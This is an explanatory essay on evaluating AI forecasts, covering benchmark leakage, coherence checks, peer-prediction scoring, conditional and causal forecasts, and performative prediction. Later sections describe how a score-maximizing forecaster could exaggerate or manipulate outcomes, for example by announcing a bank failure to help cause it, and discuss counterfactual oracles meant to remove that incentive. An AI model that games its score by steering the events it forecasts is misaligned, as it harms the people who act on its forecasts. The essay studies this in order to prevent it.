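Correcting a real score for leakage requires an assumption or a comparison from outside the test. One option is to assume that forecasting ability without leakage changes gradually over time, so any sudden drop at the cutoff must come from leakage. Another is to compare the model with a second model that can't know the outcomes but whose knowledge fades in the same way. Zhang and Stadie applied both methods to leading models and found one clear case of leakage. They compared GPT-5.5's answers about the past with ForecastBench's stored forecasts, which related GPT-5 models had made in real time. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124).

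That estimate is based on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models gave a much smaller drop of 0.034 that could be due to chance. The 0.078 drop also applies to questions near the cutoff, so it would be wrong to subtract it from all of GPT-5.5's pastcasting scores. In the experiment with two copies, the drop was about twice the average benefit from memory. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the leaky copy also learned to lean towards "no". This hurt its later forecasts and made the drop look bigger.

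The other models passed, but the tests were not very sensitive. They could reliably detect leakage only if it was at least roughly 0.05 to 0.1. Leakage several times as large as the gap between superforecasters and the best models on ForecastBench at the start of 2026 could therefore go unnoticed.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, measured memory more directly by giving models only a date and asking whether American economic growth in that quarter had been above or below 2%. Across 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024, they measured how often a model ranked a strong quarter above a weak one. Guessing should score 0.5, but small models trained only on text from before a fixed date, which couldn't have contained most of the answers, scored as high as 0.64, apparently from general associations with dates and eras. The researchers therefore used models like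 these as the baseline instead of 0.5. Their main baseline scored 0.48, and six of the seven modern models beat it significantly.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) stresses that remembering an outcome is different from using the memory in a forecast. Arunkumar and colleagues used the models' readings of Federal Reserve statements to forecast growth. Any advantage from memory was a few percent of the forecast error. Their test could reliably detect only advantages of about 9% or more, so although they can say that the models remember, they can't say whether the memory improved the forecasts.

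Training new models on old text avoids the problem altogether. *DatedGPT* (2026) trained models from scratch for a series of yearly cutoffs. But these models are tiny by current standards, with about 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so their pastcasts are weak evidence of what GPT-5.5 would have forecast.

### A frozen copy of the web

Feature leakage is easier to prevent than memory, at least if the evaluator starts early. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues) describes Bench to the Future 2, which FutureSearch built from its 1,417 questions about late 2025. When the company asked the questions, it saved about 10,100 web pages for each, some 16 million in all. Agents can search and read only these copies, so they never see later edits, and a developer can repeat the test with a different prompt or model.

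Even when a test uses web pages saved before the outcome, a search engine can rank them using later information. *ForecastGym* (2026) points out that the first Bench to the Future used live Google to search its stored pages, and the new edition uses the same search system. Other tests control what agents see in different ways. *FutureSim* (2026) replays the news of early 2026 by date, releasing about 244,000 articles over 88 simulated days, and Wang and colleagues block prediction-market sites so that agents can't look up the crowd's forecast.

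On Bench to the Future 2, agents running on Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score (0.131), followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.143), GPT-5.4 (0.151) and Grok 4.20 Beta (0.165). All had training cutoffs before October 2025. Liptay and colleagues excluded Opus 4.7, whose cutoff was January 2026, after finding leakage. Freezing the web doesn't stop a model from remembering outcomes from its training data, so such a benchmark stops working for new models within months, and FutureSearch has to keep making new ones, the latest with 1,907 questions.

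It is unclear whether the same agents would score as well on live questions. Liptay and colleagues say that agents using the frozen pages were more accurate than agents with the live web, and take this as support for the method, but the evidence is fairly weak. An earlier live-web forecast from Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 0.138, worse than the 0.131 Opus 4.6 scored with the frozen pages, though those forecasts differ in model as well as source of information. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.129 with the same live-web research, slightly better than any single agent working from the frozen pages. Higher accuracy also isn't reassuring by itself, because leakage would make forecasts about the past more accurate than live ones.

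FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) claims that systems rank similarly on past and live questions. It adds that the company's own system, developed mostly through pastcasting, placed first among 163 bots in Metaculus's summer tournament. FutureSearch is advertising its product, but Metaculus scored the tournament. A developer can therefore probably use pastcasting to find out which of two prompts is better. The scores could still be wrong even if the ranking is right, because leakage could improve every system's score by the same amount. FutureSearch also admits that a team can overfit a benchmark by repeatedly adjusting its system to the same questions.

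Pastcasting can't test most long-range forecasts. A fair test of a twenty-year forecast needs a model trained on nothing from the last twenty years, which leaves far less text for training.

### Forecasts that fit together

Coherence is agreement with the laws of probability, and an evaluator can check it without any outcomes, past or future. Suppose she asks a model, in four separate conversations, how likely the bank is to cut in June, in September, in both months, and in at least one of them. The model answers 60%, 50%, 40% and 90%. None of these looks strange. But for any two events A and B, the probabilities must satisfy

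P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B)

because adding June to September counts the case of two cuts twice. Here the left side is 110% and the right side 130%. If both cuts together have a 40% chance, the chance of at least one cut has to be 70%.

Now suppose the model has to trade at these prices, with tickets that pay £1 if the event happens. A bettor buys the June and September tickets from it for 60p and 50p. She sells it tickets on "both" and "at least one" for 40p and 90p. That leaves her 20p ahead before the bank has done anything, and the tickets then cancel out:

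| What the bank does | She collects | She pays out | Her profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut in either month | £0 | £0 | 20p |
| A cut in one month | £1 | £1 | 20p |
| A cut in both months | £2 | £2 | 20p |

At fixed prices, the trader could make unlimited profit by repeating the trade, so her profit wouldn't measure how incoherent the model is. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) instead imagine a market whose prices move as she trades. If she moves a price from f to p, she earns log(p/f) when the event happens and log((1 − p)/(1 − f)) when it doesn't. They measure the size of the violation by the largest profit she can guarantee.

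In the example, she does best by moving the four prices to about 66%, 56%, 34% and 88%. These are coherent, since both sides now add up to 122%, and she earns about 0.024 whatever the bank does. Paleka and colleagues count a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure. A model reaches roughly that level when it gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The threshold allows for small differences between runs of the same model.

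Her profit also equals the total amount by which her prices score better than the model's on the logarithmic score across all four questions. So for any incoherent set of forecasts, anyone could have calculated beforehand another set that was certain to score better. The improvement is guaranteed only for the total, not for each forecast. If the bank holds in June, raising that forecast from 60% to 66% makes its score worse.

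Paleka and colleagues ran ten checks of this kind on models from 2024, using questions from forecasting platforms and questions written from news articles. Even OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, failed the check above on 65% of the sets built from platform questions. They then asked whether less coherent models were also less accurate once the outcomes were known. The table gives correlations between the size of the violations and the Brier score, so a positive number means that coherence went with accuracy:

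| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Results on the check with the sure profit of 20p were almost unrelated to accuracy, whereas results on one check of conditional probabilities were closely related to it. That check was the best of ten, so I would not read too much into its result. The overall correlations are only a little higher than those with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam (0.55 and 0.38). Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models tend to be better at everything, and they tested few models.

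If coherence caused accuracy, making a model more coherent should improve its forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tried this by asking GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusting its answers to remove violations. The answers became more coherent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither coherence on other checks nor accuracy reliably improved. Training a model to pass coherence checks might therefore make the checks useless for measuring anything else. A model that always answers 50% passes the check in the example and several others, though it fails the one on conditional probabilities, which would require it to answer 25% (half of 50%) for both events happening.

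A more careful model can pass every coherence check and still be very inaccurate. Suppose it has confused the bank with another one that is about to raise rates. It gives 3% for a cut in June, 4% for September, 1% for both and 6% for at least one. The first two forecasts add up to 7%, as do the last two, and no bettor can make a sure profit. If the bank then cuts in both months, these four forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.93, against 0.20 for the incoherent set.

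A failed check proves that at least one forecast in the set needs to change, but doesn't show which one. A passed check proves very little, but these checks can be used however far off the outcomes are. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, and an evaluator could write similar ones for 2070.

### Other judges in place of outcomes

When outcomes are decades away or nobody will ever observe them, an evaluator can still compare a forecast with judgments from other people or models. The simplest scheme pays judges for agreeing with each other, but then someone with an unusual opinion, or with evidence that nobody else has, earns more by hiding it. Researchers have designed several payment rules to avoid this.

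The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed one in 2004 and called it the Bayesian truth serum. Each judge gives her own answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Her answer earns

log(actual share giving that answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. She earns a separate amount for predicting the shares accurately. Suppose the evaluator asks whether a cut in March would have lowered unemployment. Everyone predicts that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. Each yes then earns log(40/25), or 0.47, and each no earns log(60/75), or −0.22. The rule pays for answers that are more common than people expected, even if most people disagree with them.

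This rewards honest answers because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a small piece of evidence about everyone else's. A judge who thinks that the cut would have helped expects more people to agree with her than the average judge predicts, so "yes" is her best answer. This reasoning holds only if there are many judges who start from the same background beliefs and then form their opinions from separate evidence. Even then, the judges may all be wrong, since the rule rewards them for saying what they think.

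Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, is simpler. It rewards forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters, who work separately. If a forecaster can't coordinate with the other group, her best guess about what careful people will conclude is usually her own conclusion. The method requires the other group to be well informed and to be trying to get the answer right.

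It also requires the group to have enough information of its own. Suppose a claim starts at 50%, and a forecaster finds evidence that raises it to 80%. A single other judge has equally good but separate evidence, which will lead him to either 80% or 20%. If she is right to believe 80%, there is a 68% chance that his evidence points the same way as hers, so his average forecast is 0.68 × 80% + 0.32 × 20%, or about 61%. If her pay depends on matching him, she should say 61% rather than the 80% she believes. The gap between the two numbers shrinks towards zero as the group she is matched against has more separate evidence.

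Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, build a market on this observation. Forecasters arrive one at a time, and each sees all earlier forecasts. After every forecast, the market ends with some small probability, and the last forecast takes the place of the outcome. Someone who moved the forecast from q′ to q earns

r log(q/q′) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − q′))

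where r is the last forecast. If she moved it from 50% to 70% and the market ends at 80%, she earns 0.17. If it ends at 40%, she loses 0.17. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, because there isn't enough new evidence after them to judge them by.

Everyone after her sees her forecast, so she might try to mislead them. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that she can't gain from this if enough people with their own evidence forecast between her turn and the end of the market, provided that the others report honestly. If everybody repeats 50%, nobody earns anything. The proof assumes that the forecasters are perfectly rational, share the same background beliefs, and have pieces of evidence that are independent once the truth is given. For example, if the March cut would in fact have helped, one forecaster being misled must not make the next more likely to be misled. Srinivasan and colleagues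 haven't tested the market on people, and they describe the results of earlier experiments with related schemes as mixed.

The independence assumption is doubtful for economists who read the same journals, and it seems much weaker for language models, which are trained on largely the same text. Suppose ten models all give the answer that the March cut would have helped, and each has evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. If that evidence is independent, the odds in favour are 4 to the tenth power, or about a million to one. If all ten relied on one widely copied article, the odds are only 4 to 1, which leaves a 20% chance that the article was wrong. In that case, the market settles near 100% on a false claim and rewards every model for it.

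Forecasters who knew that they had a common source could allow for it and stop treating each other's agreement as new evidence. The market's forecasts would then be less overconfident, but the last would contain hardly more information than the first, so it would be a poor substitute for the outcome. The truth serum has a similar problem, because repeated runs of one model are not independent judges, and a quirk in training can make an answer surprisingly common among them. Reciprocal scoring between two groups of such models could reward them for sharing a mistake. Bosse and colleagues' method of resolving questions had the same weakness, because a question never went to the tiebreaker if all three Gemini agents made the same mistake on it.

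Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that an organiser with access to trusted forecasters could put them at the end of the market. This only helps if the forecasters have evidence that the models lack. For the June vote, that might be last week's wage figures or a conversation with a committee member. For the effect of a cut in March, most of the evidence anyone could add is published economics, which was probably in the models' training data.

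## Conditional forecasts, and forecasts that affect their own outcome

One of the model's statements in May was "If inflation for May comes in below 2%, there is a 90% chance of a cut in June." A simpler version, without the probability, is "If inflation comes in below 2%, the bank will cut." If inflation comes in at 1.8% and the bank leaves its rate alone, the simpler sentence is false. If inflation comes in at 3%, it isn't obvious whether the sentence is true, false or neither.

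### When the condition fails

Logic textbooks treat "if A, B" as false when A happens without B and true otherwise. On this reading, inflation of 3% makes the sentence true whatever the bank does. Some everyday reasoning fits this well. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001), someone knows only that at least one of two balls in a bag is red. She can conclude that if the first isn't red, the second is, because her information rules out the only case in which the textbook conditional would be false.

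The textbook reading gives poor results when the condition is unlikely. The same article describes a person who expects the Republicans to lose an election and rejects the claim that they will double income tax if they win. These opinions are sensible, but the textbook reading makes them inconsistent, because a Republican defeat is enough to make the rejected claim true. A model could also build up an excellent record with nonsense such as "If prices fall by 10% in May, the bank will triple its rate", which would come out true almost every year. Paul Grice defended the textbook reading by calling such sentences true but misleading to say. But this doesn't explain why the person in the example disbelieves the income tax claim even in private, when she isn't deciding what to say.

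Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed that a conditional is void unless its condition comes about. De Finetti compared it to a bet that a card will be a king if it is a club, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*. The bettor wins on the king of clubs, loses on any other club, and gets her money back on any other suit. (The philosopher Robert Stalnaker would ask instead what happens in the most similar situation where the condition holds. That makes the sentence depend on a "would have" statement, which is the subject of the next section.)

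The two readings give different probabilities. Take the sentence "If this die lands on an even number, it will land on six." The textbook conditional is true if the die lands on 1, 3, 5 or 6, so its probability is 2/3. De Finetti's bet goes ahead on 2, 4 or 6 and wins on one of them, so the probability of winning a bet that goes ahead is 1/3. Most people would say 1/3. This is the probability of B given A:

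P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

### Lewis's triviality result

The philosopher Ernest Adams held that the probability of a simple "if A, B" is always P(B given A). Stalnaker extended this to a conditional that is itself true or false. In 1976 David Lewis showed that no such conditional can exist if the equality still holds after someone learns a further fact, an assumption that looks fairly harmless.

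Let C be the sentence about the die. We can split its probability according to whether the die lands on six:

P(C) = P(C given six) × 1/6 + P(C given not six) × 5/6

By the assumption, P(C given six) is the probability of a six given that the number is both even and a six, which is 1. Similarly, P(C given not six) is 0. So P(C) is 1/6, but under the thesis it should be 1/3. Whenever A is compatible with both B and not B, the same steps reduce the probability of "if A, B" to the probability of B.

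Alan Hájek found an argument that works even if one rejects Lewis's assumption. Suppose three candidates are equally likely to win an election. If the third doesn't win, the first has a 50% chance. But any ordinary statement about who wins is true in none, one, two or all three of the equally likely cases, so its probability can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, not 1/2.

The 90% in the model's forecast can still be the probability of winning the bet, given that the bet goes ahead, even though it is not, in general, the probability that an ordinary statement is true. That conditional probability is all an evaluator needs. If inflation comes in below 2%, she scores the 90% against the June vote like any other forecast. Otherwise, she cancels the question.

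### Scoring one branch of two

Metaculus scores a conditional forecast only if its condition is met. Its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives the example of whether Alphabet, which owns Google, would fall below $1 trillion in value. Forecasters put the probability at 56% if the rival search engine Bing reached a 5% market share by March 2024, and at 44% if it didn't. Prediction markets refund bets whose condition isn't met. This is inconvenient for the markets and is one reason they offer few conditional questions.

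The Brier score stays proper under this rule, as long as the condition has some chance of occurring and the forecast doesn't influence it. But the expected penalty for a bad forecast shrinks in proportion to that chance. A forecaster who believes 50% and says 90% normally adds 0.16 to her expected score, but only 0.0016 if the condition has a 1% chance. Testing also takes much longer, because an evaluator who needs 340 scored forecasts, as in the earlier example, has to ask about 3,400 questions if each condition has a 10% chance.

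Ordinary forecasts put some limit on the branch that nobody scores, because

P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

The limit is weak for unlikely conditions. If Bing had a 10% chance of reaching its 5% share, the two Metaculus forecasts would imply a 45.2% chance that Alphabet would fall below $1 trillion. Raising the forecast conditional on Bing reaching that share from 56% to 96% would increase the overall chance only to 49.2%.

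Outcomes never test a forecaster on conditions that fail to occur. These aren't a random sample, because the conditions that do occur are mostly ones people expected and had thought about. A model could be accurate under all of those and very inaccurate under unexpected ones. For this reason, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, distinguish observational correctness, the only kind outcomes can test, from counterfactual correctness. A conditional forecast is observationally correct if it is right for every condition that has some chance of occurring, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the conditions that have no chance of occurring.

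Little is known about how well language models answer conditional questions, even when the condition occurs. Astral Codex Ten reports, without giving figures, that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models around 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The models seemed not to fully grasp the concept. By the summer of 2026, the experts Scott Alexander spoke to still thought models were worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and wouldn't guess whether they were better than an average smart person. The Institute was working on a new benchmark. Until it has results, there is little basis for assuming that near-parity on ordinary questions extends to conditional ones.

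Companies already sell conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's product documentation page *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* says that the company's system forecasts both branches together to keep them coherent. That is sensible, but coherent forecasts can still be wrong.

### An election that makes no difference

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not tell people what they want to know. Suppose that the economy before an election is bad with probability 0.5. The challenger wins with probability 0.8 if it is bad and 0.4 if it isn't. A downturn follows with probability 0.6 if the economy was bad and 0.2 if it wasn't, whoever wins. A thousand such elections would on average go like this:

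| Economy | Winner | Elections | Downturns afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Challenger | 400 | 240 |
| Bad | Incumbent | 100 | 60 |
| Not bad | Challenger | 200 | 40 |
| Not bad | Incumbent | 300 | 60 |

The challenger wins 600 elections, and downturns follow 280 of them, or 47%. The incumbent wins 400, and downturns follow 120, or 30%. The correct conditional forecasts are therefore 0.47 and 0.30. They differ because the challenger tends to win when the economy is already in trouble. In the table, the winner has no effect on the chance of a downturn, though a voter who reads the forecasts might well conclude that the challenger is bad for the economy. If a coin toss decided the election, the chance of a downturn would be 40% with either winner, which is the causal forecast.

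The gap can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the challenger's policies would cut the risk by ten percentage points in either kind of economy. The conditional forecasts would then be 37% if she wins and 30% if she loses, so she would still look like the worse choice. Scoring wouldn't reveal the problem, because both forecasts are accurate and would match the results over many elections.

In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch asked Claude Opus 5 how likely it was that AI would cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single event. The model forecast 62% if the United States passed a law pausing the training of the most advanced AI by the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. If these were causal forecasts, they would mean that the pause makes such an event about eight times as likely. But the model's written reasoning was that Congress would pass such a law only after a major shock,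 and that the shock would also bring the damage. The model gave the law a 1.5% chance of passing, so the 62% forecast will probably never be scored.

### Attempts at causal forecasts

One remedy is to add more conditions. In the election example, a forecaster who also conditions on the economy gets 60% for either winner if the economy is bad and 20% if it isn't. Averaging over the two kinds of economy gives the causal answer of 40%. The experts Alexander spoke to suggested doing this with many variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, which are too many to ask a person to forecast, but a model would need only some extra computing. Alexander adds that at least one company tries something similar, and that no studies show how well it works.

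The method depends on choosing the right variables. If the forecaster leaves out the economy, including nine other variables may not help. If she includes something that the winner affects, such as next year's budget, she hides part of the effect she is trying to measure. The Institute plans to check causal forecasts in a strategy game, where researchers can replay a saved position with one change.

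FutureSearch sells "decision forecasts", which it describes as causal forecasts for cases where a specific person supplies all the context and will soon make a decision that is hard to reverse. The company prompts the model to imagine being in the room with that person and to forecast the result of each option as a separate hypothetical. Its main example is a foundation choosing which grants to fund.

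The requirement for context matters most here because grants often go to strong applicants, so funded projects would succeed more often even if the money had no effect. If the model knows everything that the foundation knows, it learns nothing new about the applicant from the decision, and this source of confusion disappears. But if the foundation interviewed the applicant and left its impressions out of the prompt, the confusion remains.

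FutureSearch claims that its method appears to work as well as a great human forecaster giving advice. It bases this claim on the reasoning it has seen the model produce, not on outcomes. The track record it cites is for ordinary forecasts, and the company acknowledges that it has no general solution and didn't fix the example about the pause. It usefully points out that a donation has no single well-defined effect. A public grant may attract other donors and an anonymous one may not, so a causal forecast has to specify exactly what the donor does and whether other people may react.

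### Decision markets

A decision market uses conditional forecasts to make a choice. People bet on how each option would turn out, the decision maker chooses the option with the best forecast, and the market refunds bets on the other options. This gives forecasters a new reason to be dishonest.

Suppose a minister will adopt whichever of two job programmes has the higher forecast chance of success. An expert knows that the first has an 80% chance and the second 5%. If she reports this, the minister adopts the first, and her expected Brier score is 0.16. If she instead reports 4% and 5%, the minister adopts the second, and her expected score improves to about 0.05. Nobody can score the 4%, because the first programme never runs.

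Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that proper scoring rules can reward this kind of misprediction (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*). Chen and colleagues proposed that the decision maker choose partly at random. The minister might give the programme with the better forecast a 90% chance of adoption and the other a 10% chance, then divide the expert's score by the probability of the choice she made. On average, both forecasts then count in full, whichever programme the expert promotes. The expert's expected total is 0.21 for honest forecasts and 0.79 for the lie.

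Random choice also makes the decision independent of its circumstances, so the conditional forecasts become causal ones. But one time in ten, the minister has to adopt a programme that she expects to fail. Few ministers would do this, and if the expert thinks the minister will back out, the expert loses her reason to be honest.

Another option is to pay the expert partly for the success of the chosen programme. Boeken and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, adding a suitably scaled accuracy score to this payment gives her a reason to steer the minister towards the better programme and to forecast its chances accurately. Her forecast for the rejected programme still goes untested.

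### The forecast as a cause

A public forecast can change the outcome without any official decision. Suppose many customers of a high-street bank read a model's forecasts. If the published probability that the bank will fail this year is p, some customers withdraw their money, and the bank then fails with probability 0.1 + 0.8p.

| Announced probability | Actual probability | Expected Brier score |
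|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 26% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 74% | 0.20 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The only accurate announcement is 50%, and it has the worst expected score. The forecaster now controls both parts of that score, her error (p − q)² and the event's uncertainty q(1 − q), where p is the announced probability and q is the actual one. Announcing 0% or 100% adds a small error but makes the outcome much more predictable.

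The score is the same for 0% and 100%, although the bank's customers would strongly prefer 0%. If they reacted slightly more strongly, so that the probability of failure were 0.1 + 0.85p, announcing 100% would score 0.05, which is better than the 0.10 for announcing 0%. A forecaster who cared only about her score would then announce 100% and help cause the bank to fail. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and builds a class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

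### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the general problem its current name in machine learning. It opens with a lender that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper distinguishes two goals for a predictive model. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data that result from its own use. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss once its effect on the data is included. In the bank example, 50% is stable, and 0% and 100% are optimal.

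Developers often retrain a model when the data changes. A developer whose model first announces a 0% chance of failure sees 10% of such banks fail, so she retrains it to announce 10%. Then 18% fail, and after the next round 24%. Each round moves the failure rate a fifth of the remaining distance to 50%, so the forecasts become more accurate as more banks fail.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a stable point if the loss function is well behaved and the data don't react too strongly to the model. Without these conditions, it may never settle. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that if the data contain what he calls a nonzero stable signal, suitably regularized retraining converges to the direction of that signal, however large the model's effect on the outcomes. This explains why such systems can settle, but it doesn't address whether people would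 like the result.

When the influence is weaker, the exaggeration is smaller. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 70%, plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The accurate forecast is 72.2%. The forecast with the best expected score is 75%, although the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time.

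Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether a better scoring rule could prevent this. They call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once she has announced it. Their main results are:

- For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which exactly one forecast is a fixed point and another forecast scores better.
- If the world's reaction to forecasts varies smoothly and somewhat randomly from case to case, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point (leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%).
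- For yes-or-no questions with limited influence, some scoring rules bring the best forecast as close to a fixed point as one likes.
- With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this.

The solution for yes-or-no questions isn't very practical because it requires stakes that vary enormously. An expert might earn millions for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. In a simulation of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, using a version of the Brier score, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10. These were toy cases with simple reactions, and real forecasts may influence their outcomes much less.

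Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring only the forecast's error and leaving out the uncertainty in the outcome. Suppose two similar banks get the same announcement p and fail independently with the same probability q. If y₁ and y₂ record whether each one fails, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages (p − q)². Announcing 50% now gets the best expected score. But this method needs at least two independent outcomes for each forecast, while bank failures tend to spread from one bank to another and many events happen only once. It also rewards the forecaster for announcing 50%, which leaves the bank with a 50% chance of failing, when announcing 0% would leave it with a 10% chance.

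Training gives a language model an incentive to exaggerate if the developer rewards it for the accuracy of live forecasts that people act on, but not if the developer trains it on questions from last year, because its answers couldn't have changed those outcomes. Even with live forecasts, Oesterheld and colleagues show that methods which treat the latest outcomes as given tend to lead to fixed points, as does a prediction market in which every trader is small.

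### Forecasts that make themselves false

Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster who announces the probability of a large Covid outbreak but cannot give an accurate one. If she announces more than 50%, officials order social distancing and the outbreak doesn't happen, so she should have said 0%. If she announces 50% or less, they do nothing and the outbreak happens, so she should have said 100%.

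The difficulty comes from the sudden change at 50%. If officials reacted gradually, so that announcing a probability p made the chance of an outbreak 1 − p, announcing 50% would be accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues note that, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, an accurate forecast always exists if the reaction is continuous.

A forecaster who announces an 80% chance of an outbreak, and whose warning prevents it, gets a Brier score of 0.64, the same as a forecaster who announces 20% before an outbreak that happens. Only the first warned people in time. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that when we ask an AI about future risks, we want predictions that make themselves false. An evaluator who ranked warnings by accuracy would miss the value of such predictions.

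A conditional forecast can avoid the problem. "Without social distancing there will be an outbreak, and with it there won't" is accurate whatever the officials do. Climate scientists similarly project temperatures for several levels of pollution. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if one knows only which factors influence which, conditioning reliably works only when the condition blocks every path by which the forecast could affect the outcome. If the forecast also frightens people into staying at home without an order, conditioning on the order isn't enough. And if the officials do order distancing, nobody will be able to score the prediction about what happens without it.

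### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) develop Stuart Armstrong's proposal for removing a system's incentive to influence people. They call the design a counterfactual oracle. Each time the system answers a question, there is a small chance that its answer stays hidden. If it does, an automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, people read the answer and the system gets a score of zero whatever happens. Because the system can gain from accuracy only when nobody reads its answer, it has no reason to manipulate readers.

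The oracle's best answer is therefore a forecast for a world in which nobody reads it. Suppose the high-street bank has a 20% chance of failing if there is no announcement. If the oracle forecasts 20% and people read this, the chance rises to 26%. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same effect when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for the ones people read.

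This may be what people want from a warning. If officials ask about Covid, the oracle predicts the outbreak that would happen if nobody heard the warning. The prediction is useful because officials can act on it and make it false. It is less useful to the bank's customers, who want to know what will happen now that everyone has read the forecast.

The method also has practical drawbacks. The system learns only from hidden answers, so if one in a hundred is hidden, getting 340 scored forecasts takes about 34,000 questions. Somebody has to find out what happened in the hidden cases. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, doctors have to test the treatment even though nobody has seen the oracle's recommendation. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against putting the same question to a second oracle when the first answer is hidden, since people might react to the second answer. Such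 repeat questions would be hard to prevent with a chatbot that gives similar answers to millions of people.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which answers are hidden only in an imagined world that the system uses for planning. Users would always get an answer, but there would be no real hidden cases to check the forecasts against. The method would therefore depend entirely on how accurate the imagined world is.

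### When several answers would come true

Oesterheld and colleagues give another example of a bank run, in which the probability of a run changes with the forecast along a curve. If a newspaper's AI announces 10%, 60% or 90%, the probability of a run equals the number announced. All three forecasts are therefore accurate, and a system that announced any one of them in many similar cases would be perfectly calibrated.

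Accuracy still rules out some answers. For example, if the AI announced 30%, the probability of a run would be about 25%, so the forecast would mislead readers who relied on it. But accuracy is no basis for choosing between 10% and 90%. Even the expected Brier score is the same for both, at 0.09. Retraining would be an arbitrary way to choose, since it leads to 10% if the first announcement is below 60% and to 90% if it is above 60%.

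Evans and colleagues' rule of stating only what is true doesn't help the AI choose among the three forecasts, and neither does honesty, because the AI would believe whichever one it announced. Someone who announces 90% is partly deciding that the bank will probably fail, and she can't justify that decision by saying the forecast was right. The good reason for choosing 10% is that people would keep their savings. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using such a system only where there is a single accurate answer that people would welcome.

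Alternatively, the AI could privately give a regulator a list of what would follow each possible announcement. The regulator could then choose which announcement to make and take responsibility for the choice. Each item on the list is a causal forecast, and she would learn something about only the one for the announcement she made. If she announces 10% and the bank survives, the claim that announcing 90% would have caused a run becomes a counterfactual.

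## When a counterfactual is true

On 28 June 1914, the driver of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, took a wrong turn in Sarajevo and stopped the car close to Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke. A month later Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, and within days most of Europe's great powers were fighting. If a user asks a model how much the turn mattered, it might answer, "Had the archduke's driver not taken the wrong turn, there would have been no war in 1914."

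The readings of "if" in the previous section don't help with this sentence. The textbook reading makes it true simply because the driver took the turn, but that also makes "had he not taken it, there would have been a war" true. On de Finetti's reading, both are void. Changing the grammar changes the claim. "If the driver didn't take a wrong turn, war broke out anyway" is certain, because we know that war broke out, but historians can dispute "If he hadn't taken it, war would have broken out anyway." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) makes the same point with President Kennedy's assassination. If Lee Harvey Oswald didn't kill him, someone else did, but it doesn't follow that someone else would have killed him if Oswald hadn't.

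### The closest world

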